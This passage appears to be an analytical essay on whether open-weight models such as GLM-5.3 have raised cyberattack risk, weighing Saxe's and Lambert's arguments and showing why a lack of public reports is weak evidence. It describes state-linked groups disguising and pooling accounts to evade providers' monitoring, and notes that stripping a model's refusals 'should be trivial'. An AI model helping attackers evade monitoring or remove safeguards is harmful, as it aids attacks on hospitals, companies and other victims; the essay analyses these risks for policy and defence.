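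Other state-linked groups have gone to considerable trouble to keep using closed models. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (May 2026) describes one China-linked group that tried to automate registering and cancelling premium accounts. Another pooled accounts for Gemini, Claude and OpenAI's models, so that losing one would matter less. A North Korean group sent thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known flaws and check whether exploits for them worked. These groups could surely have rented a few GPUs to run open-weight models, but they apparently considered the closed models good enough to justify the work of disguising themselves.

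Disguise sometimes fails. In 2025, Anthropic detected a large-scale espionage campaign that used its own agent software. It attributed the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group and published an account that exposed some of the attackers' methods. Anthropic would not have seen those methods if the attackers had used a private model.

Some groups may be moving towards their own systems. According to Markovic, Google had found evidence by November that one Chinese group was building an automated attack framework, probably for espionage. The group may still use closed models with it. Google's evidence overall probably overstates the share of misuse that involves closed models, because the company can directly observe misuse of Gemini but can't similarly observe a model in a government's own data center.

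### Saxe and Lambert on how much has changed

In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* (June 2026), security researcher Joshua Saxe argues that the provider's logs were the main thing holding attackers back. A hacker could open false accounts and word requests cleverly, but the provider still recorded the work. If the provider later discovered the account, defenders would learn the hacker's methods, goals and targets. Saxe thinks this risk had limited attackers' use of agents since late 2025.

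On this account, GLM-5.2 removed that risk. It was the first open-weight model widely considered capable of long tasks, and it could run on eight H200 GPUs in a warehouse. Training it to accept any request "should be trivial". Saxe expected illegal markets to emerge for hosting such models and for their harnesses. The essay recommends giving defenders the best closed models quickly, even if attackers sometimes get access too.

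The argument depends on how much the logs had deterred people. Google's May report describes attackers who used closed services on an industrial scale despite the logs, which is a reason to doubt that the deterrent was strong. But people whom the logs frightened off would not appear in Google's data, so the report can't show how many there were. One reader of Saxe's essay was surprised that attackers hadn't already adopted DeepSeek's V4 models, which seemed powerful enough. The reader suggested that large models were still hard to deploy and that hosted versions exposed users to monitoring. If so, the frictions had deterred some attackers.

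In early October, more than a month after Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert wrote that there was little public evidence that much had changed, although the model had by all measures reached the level of ability that made Mythos Preview seem so dangerous. Lambert argued that even if Anthropic had accidentally released the weights of Mythos in April, the world would have been "more or less fine", with more security incidents but no sudden jump in risk. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) reprints and reconsiders this argument. A week before Lambert first made it, Fasano and colleagues had concluded that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increased the abilities available to malicious actors. Both claims can be true, since attackers may gain an ability well before they do much with it.

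Later that month, software companies disclosed so many critical flaws that people began calling the month "Black October". Lambert responded on October 30, largely standing by the argument but admitting to being "nervous" about it. Lambert conceded that "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the industry maintains software.

Lambert is fairly calm mainly because finding a flaw is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a web page that could take files from the computer of anyone who visited it in Firefox, but a criminal would still have to get victims to visit the page. Saxe thinks most cybercrime has no single bottleneck, and that private agents could help with many tasks at once, including writing malware and keeping up long conversations with scam victims. If Saxe is right, the remaining steps of an attack give less protection than Lambert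 supposes.

The events of the autumn don't settle the dispute, because several things changed at once. According to Markovic, Google counted 22 attacks in August on flaws that had no fix yet, compared with an average of eight a month in 2025. Z.ai released GLM-5.3's weights only in late August, so the model can account for little of that increase. The framework in the FBI's warning was also in use by August. The number of disclosed flaws is a particularly poor measure of harm, because many disclosures come from defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that organisations with early access to Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 flaws in critical software.

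By late November, though, Lambert's factual premise was weaker than in early October. The NCSC had named open models as one reason for cheaper attacks, and Google had for the first time found attackers discovering and exploiting flaws without human involvement. Neither had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 or to a stripped copy of it. The attacks the NCSC described fit the acceleration Lambert predicted better than a sudden jump, but they also look much like the automated campaigns Saxe expected before the end of the year.

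### What the lack of reports can show

The public will learn that an attacker used a stripped model only if the victim notices the attack, an investigator recognises the work of an AI, and some evidence identifies the model. Identifying a self-hosted model is especially difficult because the victim's records show only what reached its network, and there may be no provider with a record of the rest. Google could identify the kinds of model behind the exposed server only because the operator had failed to secure it.

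The effect on the evidence is easy to calculate. Suppose each serious attack with a stripped model has the same small chance r of leading to a public report that identifies the model. If there have been n such attacks, and the reports are independent of each other, then:

chance of no reports = (1 − r)ⁿ

| Attacks that took place | Chance of no reports if r is 5% | Chance of no reports if r is 0.5% |
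|---|---|---|
| 3 | 86% | 99% |
| 10 | 60% | 95% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 61% |

If investigators identify the model in one attack out of 20, a month without reports nearly rules out a hundred attacks but is little evidence against three. If they identify it in one out of 200, even a hundred attacks would probably produce no reports. Nobody knows the true rate, but it was presumably very low in the first weeks after GLM-5.3's release because investigations often take months. Lambert's observation in early October was therefore weaker evidence than the same observation would be a year later.

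The lack of reports is still some evidence against widespread harm, because such harm would be visible even if nobody could identify the model involved. Hospitals would lose access to their computer systems, and companies would report losses. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest against the prediction that open models would quickly cripple essential services. It does little to rule out covert use by a few capable groups, for instance for spying.

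Attackers also differ in how visible they are. Google's analysts say the current frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch. A surge of crude automated attacks should therefore show up in the reports fairly soon, as it apparently did in November. The analysts expect these attacks to become stealthier as the tools improve. Reports would then reveal less about how often attackers use AI, even if that use were growing.
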